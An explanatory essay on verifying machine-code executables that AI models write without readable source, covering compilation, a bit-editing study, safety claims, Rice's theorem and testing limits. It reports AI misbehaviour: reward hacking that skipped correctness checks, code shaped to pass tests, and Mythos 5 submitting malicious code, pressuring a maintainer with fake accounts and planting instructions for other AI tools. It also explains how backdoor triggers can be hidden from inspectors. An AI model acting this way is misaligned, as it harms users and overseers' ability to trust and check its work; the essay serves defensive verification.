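# Verifying machine-generated executables when no trustworthy human-readable source exists

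## What source code, compilers and executables are

An executable, or binary, is a file of machine instructions and data that a computer runs directly. People usually write source code rather than writing these instructions by hand. Source code is text in a programming language, such as C, that other people can read and change. A program called a compiler translates it by fixed rules into machine code, the numeric instructions of one kind of processor. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known flaws in compiled software, describes the binary as "what vendors ship and devices run".

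Someone who wants to know what a program does normally reads the source code and trusts the compiler to have translated it faithfully, and almost nobody reads the resulting executable. The software blogger es617 points out that programmers have left this translation to machines for decades, and says they trust compilers because the same input produces the same output, which makes bugs reproducible. es617 also calls compilers "formally specified", which overstates how rigorously most of them are defined. When an AI model writes or edits the executable itself, whoever decides whether the file may run has no source to read and no fixed rules of translation to trust.

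### One small function in several forms

Here is a complete function in C. It takes two signed integers, meaning whole numbers that may be negative, and returns the larger.

```c
int max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }  // larger of two signed integers
```

The part after `return` is a compact if-else: if `a` is greater than `b`, the answer is `a`, otherwise `b`. A compiler for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design, can turn the line into three instructions. In assembly language, a notation with one line of text per machine instruction, they are:

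```
cmp  w0, w1
csel w0, w0, w1, gt
ret
```

`w0` and `w1` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. According to Arm's introductory guide *Learn the architecture* (2022), a function receives its first argument in register 0 and its second in register 1, and `w0` and `w1` refer to the lower 32 bits of those registers. So `a` arrives in `w0` and `b` in `w1`, and the function returns its result in `w0`.

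The first instruction compares two registers. According to Arm's *CMP (shifted register)* (2026), it subtracts one from the other, discards the difference and sets one-bit flags that record, for example, whether the result was zero or negative. The second instruction is a "conditional select", which checks a condition against those flags. According to Arm's *CSEL* (2026), it copies the first source register to the destination if the condition holds, and the second if it does not. The condition here is `gt`, greater than, so `w0` ends up with the larger number. The last instruction jumps back to the calling code. According to Arm's *Return from subroutine* (2026), it takes the address from register 30 unless the instruction specifies another register.

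The processor never sees that text either. Every AArch64 instruction is a 32-bit number, and the function is really this:

| Machine word (hexadecimal) | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6b01001f | `cmp w0, w1` | compare a with b, set the flags |
| 1a81c000 | `csel w0, w0, w1, gt` | keep a if it was greater, otherwise take b |
| d65f03c0 | `ret` | return to the caller |

The numbers are not arbitrary. Written in binary and split into the fields that Arm defines, the middle one is

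```
000 11010100 00001 1100 00 00000 00000
```

The first bits identify the instruction and its 32-bit form. The remaining bits give the number of the second source register (1), the condition (1100, the code for `gt`), two more fixed bits, the first source register (0) and the destination (0). Grouped in fours and written in hexadecimal, the bits are 1a81c000. The function needs only these twelve bytes to run, and an executable holds them among thousands or millions of others.

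Most compilers translate C into intermediate code before producing machine words. A well-known example is LLVM IR, the intermediate code of LLVM, a toolkit on which many compilers are built. According to the LLVM manual, LLVM IR has three equivalent forms: a structure in the compiler's memory, a compact file called bitcode, and readable text. In LLVM IR, the whole body of the function can become a single operation, `llvm.smax.i32`. This operation compares two values as signed integers and returns the larger, according to a comment in Debian's *smax.ll*, a compiler test file.

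Some programs are shipped as intermediate code. W3C (2026), the web standards body, defines WebAssembly as a "safe, portable, low-level code format". Browsers receive programs in this format and do the final translation themselves. The Linux kernel similarly accepts small programs in another intermediate format, eBPF bytecode.

### What compilation discards

Most of the C line is missing from the three words, including the names `max`, `a` and `b` and the comment. Almost all information about the type `int` is missing too. The use of `w` registers shows that the values are 32 bits wide, but only the condition code shows that they are signed. A reference sheet from Princeton University lists "greater than" as the condition to use after comparing signed numbers and "higher" as the one for unsigned numbers. Arm encodes `gt` as 1100 and `hi` as 1000. Changing that one bit turns the middle word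 into 1a818000, which computes the larger of two *unsigned* numbers. Given −1 and 1, the original returns 1, but the altered version returns −1, because the bit pattern for −1, read as an unsigned number, is 4,294,967,295. The two versions differ in only one of their 96 bits, and they agree whenever both inputs are positive. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all.

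The losses happen at different stages. Comments go first. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on restoring variable names, explains that the compiler drops them when it parses the text. Names can survive into the executable, which may contain a symbol table listing functions and their addresses, and debugging information that maps instructions back to source lines and variables. An appendix to *SK2Decompile* (2025) covers "stripping", which removes both and makes the file smaller without changing the program's behaviour. Vendors commonly strip the executables they ship, so analysis tools have to invent names, such as `FUN_0013a1f0`, an example from *Behavioral Containment*.

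Compiling also discards the source's structure, though this is harder to see in so short a function. The programmer could have written a four-line `if` and `else` in place of the question mark, and a compiler could produce the same three instructions, so the output doesn't show which version was written. The same source can also produce different instructions. A compiler that chose "greater than or equal" over "greater than" would emit a different middle instruction, but the function would still be correct, since it doesn't matter which number is returned when the two are equal.

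Larger programs lose more information when compiled. A record with named fields (a patient's name, weight and dose, say) becomes a block of memory and some numeric offsets. Optimisation then rearranges what is left. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of source recovery by AI models, lists loop unrolling, which writes out repeated steps in sequence, and the removal of code that can have no effect. Compilers also "inline" functions, copying the body of one into another that calls it. A compiler would very likely inline `max` because it is so small, and the executable would then contain no separate `max` function, only the compare and select inside the function that called it. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) concludes from losses of this kind that tools cannot in general recover the original source. They can only build some higher-level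 text that fits the evidence.

Of the information lost in compilation, the record of what the code was meant to do matters most for deployment. Suppose the comment beside the function had been "cap the dose at the limit". A reader with the source would notice the mistake, because a cap needs the smaller of the two numbers and the function returns the larger. The mistake would not be visible from the twelve bytes alone, which correctly compute a maximum. Source code may not record anyone's intentions, and its comments may be false, but it gives people a place to write down what they intend, and readers can then notice when the code does something else.

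### What people use source code for

OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), an entry in an open-source security glossary, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", a definition taken from a software licence. Modifying a program is the most common use of its source code, and without the source it is slow, specialised work. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, described engineers who had to work out a binary's structure, devise and apply a patch by hand, and then manually analyse and test the result, with "minimal assurances" that the system would still work as intended.

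Code review depends on reviewers being able to see what changed. When a programmer proposes an edit to source code, a colleague reads the few lines that differ and decides whether to accept it. Once compiled, the same edit may shift the address of everything after it in the executable, making a small change look large.

People also read source to look for faults, and the parts that compilers discard help them do so. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) cites research finding that comments, names and types all measurably help people understand a program. Kohli and colleagues list vulnerability detection, malware analysis and licence checks among the reasons for recovering missing source.

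Source code also helps people trace responsibility for faults. Version-control systems keep every past state of the source and can show who last changed each line, when, and with what explanation, a feature programmers call "blame". After an incident, an investigator can trace the faulty behaviour to a line, the line to an edit, and the edit to the people who wrote and approved it. es617 ranks the risks of AI-written code by whether people can still investigate it this way. If an AI model writes source that nobody reviews, people can still audit the code afterwards, but if it writes binaries, es617 says there is "nothing to audit". That goes too far, because security analysts audit binaries for a living, and *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* describes access to source as rare in their work. But they start from the twelve bytes, without an edit history.

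### Three ways to lack trustworthy source

The phrase "no trustworthy source" covers three different predicaments, and the remedies differ.

**The source never existed.** A model emits machine code directly, or someone alters an executable in place. The prompt can't substitute for source, because it does not determine the program. es617 notes that the same input to an AI model might give different output. The code also doesn't have to look like a compiler's output. Arm's guide says that the architecture places few restrictions on how registers are used, and that the calling rules matter when code has to interact with other people's code or with a compiler's. Within its own code, a machine-written program could pass `a` and `b` in any registers. When source has been lost, the person judging the executable is in much the same position, though old manuals or former developers may help.

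**The source exists, but nothing ties it to the shipped executable.** Suppose a supplier hands over the C line above with an executable containing 1a818000. Every reviewer who reads the C will approve it, but a different program will run. This can happen without bad faith, because files get separated, versions drift, and a build machine may have used an older copy. The link can be lost so completely that researchers build tools to guess it. *PLC-Bin2Src* (2026) presents a method for finding which source file corresponds to a binary from an industrial controller, a small computer that runs factory equipment. The method relies partly on function names that survive in both files, so a routine called `ACOSH` in the binary is matched to `ACOSH` in the source. Matching names is a sensible way to find a candidate, but it would be a poor way to detect tampering, since anyone who altered the instructions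 could leave the name alone.

**Something called source exists, but no person reads it.** Sometimes nobody realistically can. A model might emit a million lines of LLVM IR, which an engineer could in principle go through line by line because it is text, but that doesn't make the program understandable. The licence definition of source is also awkward here. If only a model ever modifies the program, the "preferred form" for modification is whatever suits the model, and that could be the executable.

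In other cases people could read the code but do not. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. The team instead judges its software by running it through scenarios. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior". It is also hard to see who would be named in the blame record.

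StrongDM is unusual in making this a rule, but the practice itself is less unusual. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular software repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and other agents did all the reviewing on a further 7,625. That leaves 5,350, or roughly 16%, where a person took a recorded part in the review. The true share is probably higher, since maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a 2026 report and found that 48% always verify AI-generated code before committing it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how some open-source projects have responded with policies that permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

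One file can be in more than one of these situations. For example, a vendor might compile source code that people have only partly read, patch the executable by hand, and ship it without recording the compilation or the patch.

People ran executables without seeing their source long before AI. Buyers of closed-source software have always done so, relying on the vendor's word for what the files contained. For old systems, there may be no vendor left to ask. Antonio Bianchi of Purdue University told UC Santa Barbara that many computers in trucks, airplanes and medical devices run software whose source and original build tools are unavailable. Bianchi was a researcher on Assured Micropatching, a DARPA programme to repair such software. DARPA (2025) reports that the programme produced small patches for military binaries whose original source version, build process or both were missing. Each patched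 file is also a modest example of code without source.

By 2025 US agencies were treating the gap as a general weakness. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, asked manufacturers to design software so that outsiders can examine the shipped artifacts "rather than just source code". The vendor of closed software normally has the source code, and a court or a customer with enough leverage can demand to see it. When a model has written the executable directly, there may be no source code to see.

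## What AI models can do with machine code, and the case for skipping the compiler

At a meeting with staff of his AI company, xAI, on 11 February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that "maybe even by the end of this year" people would stop bothering with code because "the AI just creates the binary directly". He added that an AI could make a much more efficient binary than any compiler can. These remarks appear in a transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026). Musk also made the meeting public on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

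By early December 2026 this had not happened. AI models were writing a great deal of software, but as source code for ordinary compilers to translate. Moadel (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that by May the AI company Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. According to Moadel, Anthropic worried that human review would become the bottleneck, a concern that assumes there is still code people can review. Musk repeated the prediction in August but did not claim that it had come true. Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026), a Chinese newswire item, still describes dropping source code as "the next step".

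The website *an AI writes the machine code* (llmtobinary, 2026) comes closer to what Musk described. A visitor describes a program, and an AI writes its machine code byte by byte, without source code or a compiler. However, the code is for ANMA-1, a virtual chip that runs in the browser and was designed for an AI to program. The site therefore provides little evidence about how well an AI could write machine code for an Arm or Intel processor.

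### The case for leaving the compiler out

A compiler works under constraints that a model would not have. It has to preserve the source program's behaviour for every input the language allows, including inputs that will never occur, using a fixed set of transformations. Suppose a program sorts a long list and then uses only the smallest item. A compiler will generally keep the sort, because the programmer asked for it. Anyone who knows the program's purpose can replace the sort with a single pass through the list. Musk seems to have meant something like this when he spoke of asking for an optimised binary "for this particular outcome".

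This example is weaker than it looks, because a model could make the same improvement in the source and leave the translation to the compiler. Only a narrower set of gains requires working below the source, and these come from choosing better instructions, using registers in ways a compiler would not, and ignoring the usual calling rules inside the program's own code. These gains can be real for small, heavily used routines, as some of the systems described below show.

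Skipping the compiler is more obviously useful when the source is missing or the build no longer works, because a model that can edit the executable doesn't need the source or a working build.

The computer scientist Nir Shavit goes further than Musk in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He expects code to develop as chess and Go programs did, which first imitated people and then, after training against themselves, produced moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people test from outside, much as physicists probe nature, and other AI tools would establish whether they were correct and safe. Maintenance would not need readable code, because the AI that wrote a program "can always be brought back to analyze or modify it".

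Some evidence suggests that models can make sense of code that wasn't written for people to read. Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the binary challenges in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shavit's argument is weakest where it says "always." Suiche (2026) reports in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, for every customer within days of its release. A company that relied on Fable 5 alone to maintain its software would have had to find a replacement, with no readable code to give it.

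### Cheap, repeatable and well tested

Most of the replies to Musk are about economics. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, while compiling uses only processor time, which is much cheaper. Glauber Costa, founder of the database company Turso, made this basic point on X, and engrlog (2026) develops it in *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*. engrlog estimates that compiling a fairly complex C program takes a few hundred milliseconds and costs a fraction of a cent, and that compiling the whole Linux kernel costs less than a dollar. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, cost $25 per million tokens of output, and engrlog expects a modest binary to need millions of tokens.

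Musk had also endorsed a post calling direct generation the most energy-efficient approach to computing. In response, engrlog cites measurements of an older model, Llama 65B, which used about 4 joules per output token. At that rate, a million tokens would take a little over one kilowatt-hour. That is far more than a compiler uses, but it is a one-off use of energy, and a binary that ran slightly faster on thousands of servers could save at least as much. Whether direct generation saves energy therefore depends on how widely the program runs and how often somebody changes it.

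Costa's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that an AI better at compiling than existing compilers would write a compiler and use that from then on. The new compiler would apply whatever the model had discovered about good machine code to everyone's software, with little computation. The argument covers most of what people want from a compiler, though not tricks that work for only one program.

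Compilers are also more reliable. The main ones are repeatable and have been tested for decades on an enormous amount of software, and a few, such as CompCert, have a mathematical proof of correctness. A model's lack of repeatability matters little if someone generates a file once, checks it and keeps it, but it matters a great deal when the program has to change, because a new request might alter parts that nobody asked to alter. With source code, a programmer can edit a few lines and leave the rest as it was. The same source also compiles for different processors, whereas a model writing binaries would have to produce a separate file for each, and somebody would have to check every one.

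engrlog makes a further claim that has aged badly, which is that a language model cannot produce correct binary output at all. Nine months later there were measurements.

### Editing an executable bit by bit

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, tested whether models can change a program by editing its bits. He wrote 100 small tasks, each a short request to change an AArch64 executable of about 1.5 kilobytes. Thirty tasks required changing a value, such as raising a threshold from 56 to 84; 35 required changing a decision, such as turning "smaller than" into "greater than"; and 35 required adding new logic, such as a guard against division by zero.

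Each model received the whole file as ones and zeros, eight digits per byte. In half the runs it also received a disassembler listing, which shows the same bytes as assembly instructions with their addresses. Chacón Sartori also varied how much source information came with the request, using five levels: nothing, declarations only, an outdated version of the source, the actual source, or the exact source change wanted. Testing six models on 100 tasks under all ten combinations of these conditions took 6,000 runs.

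Each model had one attempt and could not use tools or run anything. It answered with search-and-replace edits to the bits, and no edit could change the file's length. Five to eight hidden tests per task then ran the edited file and checked both the new behaviour and the old behaviour that was meant to be preserved. A run counted as solved only if every test passed.

| Model | Solved, bits only (of 500) | Solved, with listing (of 500) | Mean output tokens, bits only | Mean output tokens, with listing |
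|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 | 498 | 1,363 | 1,058 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 | 490 | 42,985 | 7,240 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 190 | 3,260 | 6,500 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 112 | 20,171 | 12,952 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 | 142 | 54,792 | 42,575 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 | 90 | 30,104 | 26,761 |

Claude did nearly as well without the listing as with it. DeepSeek's model did much worse without it, and 254 of its 500 runs hit the limit of 60,000 output tokens before giving an answer, compared with none when it had the listing. The other four models failed most of their runs with or without it.

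Source code made surprisingly little difference. With no source information, Claude solved 94 of 100 runs from the bits alone, and DeepSeek's model solved 33 without the listing and 96 with it. These results are encouraging for someone whose source is lost. The statistical tests found an effect of source information only for these two models, and only when they had no listing.

Of 3,519 unsolved runs, only 548 produced an edit that fit the file but failed a test. The rest were never tested because they ran out of tokens, gave no edit or gave one that did not fit the file. One common mistake was getting the byte order wrong. A disassembler prints the middle instruction of the `max` function as 1a81c000, but the file stores its bytes in reverse, as 00 c0 81 1a. The four weaker models often copied the printed order and then searched for bytes that were not there. Chacón Sartori counted 242 such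 edits, 65 of which would have solved the task with the bytes reversed. A simple script can catch this mistake before anyone applies the edit.

#### One bit off

Claude failed 11 of its 1,000 runs, and in ten of those the code it wrote differed from the compiler's version by a single bit. Eight of the failures came from one family of tasks, in which Claude had to make a program that already rejected numbers above one limit also reject numbers below another.

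To check that a number is between 16 and 65, a compiler can subtract 16 and make one *unsigned* comparison with 49. If the input is 10, the subtraction gives −6, which an unsigned comparison treats as a number above four billion, so the program rejects it. In the failed runs, Claude wrote the subtraction and the comparison correctly but kept the original program's signed condition, "greater than". Since −6 is not greater than 49, the edited program accepts 10. The correct condition was "higher", which differs from "greater than" by the same bit that distinguished the two versions of `max`.

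The errors recurred when Chacón Sartori sent the ten prompts involved five more times each. Counting the original runs, 43 of 60 answers failed, and all 43 kept the signed condition. Writing the file in hexadecimal did not fix the problem, but adding the listing did. Running the same model again on the same bits is therefore a poor check on its work, because it tends to repeat the mistake. Checking with a different tool or a different view of the file helps more.

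#### Smaller than the compiler's change

Many edits that passed differed from what a compiler would have produced. On tasks that required changing instructions, Claude solved 423 runs with the listing, and in 209 of them it changed fewer bytes than recompiling the modified source would have. DeepSeek's model did so in 171 of its 416 solved runs. One edit removed the instruction that sets the frame pointer, a register that helps debuggers trace which function called which, and used the space for a new test that jumped to code already in the program.

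A small change is attractive when somebody has to patch a device and wants to disturb as little as possible, but the tests may not cover its side effects. For example, no test in the study would show that a debugger could no longer track its place in the program. These edits also do not support Musk's claim about efficiency, since Chacón Sartori counted changed bytes and did not time the programs.

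When asked to reverse a yes-or-no test, several models swapped the two messages the program prints instead of changing the test. The output is correct, but the program still makes the old decision, and any later code that relied on it would behave incorrectly. On the instruction tasks without the listing, gpt-oss-120b solved 26 runs, 20 of them without changing any instructions.

#### How far the result stretches

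The executables were tiny, and Chacón Sartori built them in a way that made them easier to edit. AArch64 instructions are all four bytes long, so replacing one never moves the others. On x86-64, the design used in most PCs and servers, instructions vary in length, and an edit may require rearranging the code around it. His compiler settings also left unused padding after each function, and in 34 of the 35 tasks that added logic, the reference solution put part of the new code there. In a tightly packed file, the model would have to find space elsewhere and calculate the jumps there and back.

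Each task also corresponded to changing one line of source. Chacón Sartori cites research in which the median security fix was 7 lines and the median for other bug fixes was 16. An ordinary compiler had produced every file from C, so the models were making small repairs to its output, and none wrote a whole program.

Cost also depends on whether the model is patching a program or writing a whole one. Claude's edits cost about 5.5 cents per solved run from the bits alone, and DeepSeek's model cost 1.2 cents with the listing. Both are very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so Costa's objection hardly applies to patching. In the hexadecimal runs, a prompt containing a file of about 1,526 bytes took 3,952 tokens, including instructions, or at most about 2.6 tokens per byte. At that rate, writing out a one-megabyte executable would take up to 2.6 million tokens, or roughly $65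 at the price engrlog quotes, before any reasoning or failed attempts. Somebody might pay that once for a program that runs on a million machines, but developers who now recompile many times a day wouldn't want to pay it after every small change.

### What other machine-written code leaves to read

Most of the other well-known cases of AI working at a low level leave more for a person to read than these edits do.

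The oldest of them is AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023 and which was not a language model. It treated sorting as a game in which each move added one assembly instruction, and it was rewarded for routines that were correct and fast. It found shorter routines for sorting three and five items than the human-written ones. DeepMind translated its discoveries into C++ and contributed them to LLVM's standard library, where programmers can read them. The new routines were up to about 70% faster for sequences of five items but under 2% faster for very long lists. Such routines run so often that even small gains are worth having.

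SuperCoder applies language models to a broader version of the task. Chacón Sartori explains that the aim is to produce assembly programs that run faster than an optimising compiler's output. A 2025 version of the work reported an average speed-up of nearly one and a half times over GCC, a standard C compiler, at a high optimisation setting. This supports Musk's claim about efficiency, at least for small programs. A specialist can read the assembly, which an assembler translates into bytes almost line for line. The C program that the model started from is still available as a description of what the assembly should do, but only tests check that the two match.

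GPU kernels are small programs that run in parallel on graphics processors, and they account for much of the cost of training and running AI models. Models usually write them in languages such as CUDA or Triton, so people can read the source. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked at a lower level in 2025, when it edited the intermediate code that a compiler had produced for one kernel and made the kernel about 32% faster. Human experts then checked the result. Optimizing for speed is risky when the checks are weak. The same year, Sakana AI had to revise the results of its AI CUDA Engineer after discovering that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it skip some of the correctness checks.

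In February 2026 Anthropic released a C compiler that Claude had written, which is close to what Costa said a capable AI would do. Anthropic also published the compiler's Rust source code, design documents and full edit history, so Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, could examine it closely in *The Claude C Compiler*. He found a "competent textbook implementation" with nothing new in it. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them. He saw this by reading the code, and it would have been much harder to see from only the compiler's executable and test results.

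Source code can be readable without anyone having read it. Suiche describes how Fable 5 wrote the core of a Windows-style operating system in 38 minutes, producing about 5,100 lines of Rust that started up in an emulator and passed all its own tests. The model wrote the code faster than Suiche could review it. The comments in the code often explain its design, such as why certain entries in a processor table must be in a particular order. They are Suiche's only record of those reasons, because Anthropic's service returned none of the model's private reasoning. If Fable had written the same system directly as machine code, the entries would still be in the right order, but no comment would warn the next person or model against changing it.

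## Deciding what has to be shown before deployment

People use "safe" for at least four different claims about an executable, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another. No tool can therefore answer the general question of whether an executable without source is safe. The evaluator, meaning whoever has to approve or refuse the file, needs to choose a claim before choosing a method.

### Four claims about one small service

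Suppose a model has written the executable for a small network service on a hospital ward. Another computer sends the service a patient number and the name of a drug. The service looks up the patient's weight in a file, calculates a dose, and replies with that dose or the permitted limit, whichever is smaller.

The evaluator may want to establish the file's provenance by showing that a particular model wrote this exact file in response to a particular request, and that nobody has changed it since. A signed record can show this if it includes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the file's bytes.

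Correspondence is the claim that the executable behaves as a given source program or specification requires. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. The ward's specification, for example, might require the program to answer every valid request with the smaller of the two numbers.

A bounded property is narrower and ignores the program's purpose. For example, the service might never read or write outside its own memory, or it might make only the system calls on a short list. (A system call is a request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or send data.)

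The remaining claim is that the program has no hidden behaviour. The usual worry is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that serves someone other than the user and is usually set off by a trigger. In the ward's service, for example, a request with one special patient number might produce a copy of the whole patient file.

Even perfect provenance does not prevent a wrong dose, because the signed record correctly identifies the model that produced the executable whether or not that model confused "smaller" with "larger". If the model also supplied C code containing a backdoor, an executable that faithfully matches that source will have the same backdoor. The ward's specification covers only valid requests, so a program could satisfy it completely and still do anything when a malformed request arrives.

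The bounded property is the easiest to overrate. The service needs permission to read the patient file and to send replies, and a backdoor that sends out the whole file needs only those same two permissions. A correct proof that the service stays in its memory and makes only the listed system calls would therefore not rule out this backdoor.

The claims overlap in places. A memory error can let an outsider take control of a service, and a producer who wanted a deniable backdoor could leave such an error in on purpose, so a proof of memory safety rules out that kind of backdoor. Correspondence to a specification would exclude other backdoors too if the specification fixed the reply to every possible request, valid or not, and every other effect on the outside world. Hardly any software has such a specification, but "no hidden behaviour" means little until somebody has written down the agreed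 behaviour.

A recent result is an example of a carefully stated claim. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where automated testing tools feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open processor design.

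With the claim stated this precisely, an evaluator can see what it leaves out. A library could pass even if it returned wrong answers without reporting an error, or contained a backdoor that exited normally. The proof also wouldn't cover a hospital computer with an Intel processor, which would run a different executable.

### Errors, compromised tools and hostile producers

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what could have gone wrong with the producer, whether a person, a company or a model.

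A producer may make unintentional mistakes. These are the easiest problem to deal with because they are not designed to evade the evaluator's tests. They are not random, however, as Claude's recurring one-bit error in Chacón Sartori's tests showed. Ordinary use may never trigger such an error, so testers also need to try values at and around every limit.

An honest producer may also have compromised tools. Someone may have tampered with its compiler, a library it copies in, or the model that writes its code. The producer's genuine signature and sincere assurances don't rule out such tampering. Provenance has to cover everything the producer used, and any check on the result should avoid relying on the same tools.

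The hardest case is a producer that acts against the user. It can choose when to misbehave, and it may know or guess what the tests will be. Until recently, such a producer would have been a dishonest vendor or employee. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a July cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The test ran with internet access and without the developer's cyber safeguards, and the attempt caused no real-world harm.

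AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how a human maintainer caught and rejected malicious code while reviewing a proposed change to an open-source project. This kind of review is much harder when the change arrives as machine code. The model also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find and follow. If that had worked, honest developers would have been producing software with compromised tools.

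Asking a model about its intentions is a poor safeguard, so its statement that an executable is harmless should count for little. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

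An evaluator does not always need to assume that the producer is hostile. For a program that resizes holiday photos on a computer with no network connection, planning for mistakes may be enough. The ward's service handles private records and affects treatment, so the evaluator has good reason to plan for sabotage too. The evaluator should record the chosen assumption beside the claim, because a test plan designed to catch mistakes can look thorough and still give no protection against sabotage.

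### Why no tool can judge every program

No tool can correctly determine, for every executable, whether it could leak the patient file. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always determine correctly whether the program has that property.

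To see why, suppose the leak-detecting tool existed. For any program P, we could build a new service that runs P without sending anything and then, if P finishes, sends out the patient file. The new service leaks the file if and only if P finishes, so we could use the tool to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. The tool therefore cannot exist, and a similar construction works for other properties.

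Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, which a tool could check in principle but not in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states.

Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that handles every program, so it doesn't rule out proofs about the one program an evaluator has to decide on. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are about particular programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, also presents a machine-checked proof of how a Linux process behaves, from start to finish, while running one complete x86 executable.

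Leip's reasons for working on the executable also apply to code without source. A proof about source code is useful only if the compiler translates that source correctly. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted base, the tools, models and assumptions that must be right for a check to mean anything. A proof about the executable does not depend on the compiler, and it also works for machine code that a person or model wrote directly.

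Rice's theorem concerns a tool that must give a verdict on every program, so it also allows a checker that sometimes can't reach one. An evaluator can use such a checker because they are free to refuse a file. The checker accepts a program only when it can prove the property and rejects everything else, including some good programs. Computer scientists call an analysis "sound" if it never accepts a program that lacks the property it checks. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejected every program would be sound. The practical difficulty is keeping the number of good programs it rejects tolerably low, and producers can help by writing code in a form that the checker can analyze.

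### What a clean run of tests establishes

Testing doesn't require understanding how the program works, and its results can be used to bound the failure rate. If a service fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so if *n* such tests all pass, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

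For the ward's service, 300,000 clean tests would put the failure rate below about 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 requests a day, that could still mean one wrong dose every hundred days. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

By the same arithmetic, a few trials reveal little about a model that misbehaves only occasionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, five independent runs would all look clean about 31% of the time. The real runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Executables can break the independence assumption too. For example, a service that fails only after running for a month will pass any number of shorter tests that restart it each time.

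The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The altered `max` function, which compares its inputs as unsigned numbers, gives the wrong answer whenever exactly one input is negative. Testers who picked both inputs at random from all 32-bit values would hit such a pair half the time and find the fault almost at once, but those who used only positive numbers, as anyone testing doses might, would never find it. Their 3/*n* bound would be correct for positive numbers but would not cover negative ones.

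A hostile producer can exploit this gap. Suppose the backdoor in the ward's service opens only when one 64-bit field of a request holds a particular value. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion a second, which is far faster than any network service could reply, would take about 585 years. A million machines could do it in about five hours, but if the producer used a 128-bit trigger instead, they would need about ten million billion years.

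All of this is consistent with the 3/*n* rule. The failure rate on random requests is tiny, but whoever planted the backdoor does not send random requests. To find a trigger like this, the evaluator has to look inside the file, and researchers have measured how often auditors who do so succeed. A careless producer might leave the trigger value readable in a compare instruction, but a careful one could store only a hash of it, so that an inspector who found the comparison would still not know which value passes.

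### Whether code can hide from every inspector

Cryptographers have studied how far this kind of hiding can go. An obfuscator is a program that makes other programs unintelligible without changing their behavior. Ideally, the rewritten program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that an inspector could learn nothing more from its code than from running it on chosen inputs.

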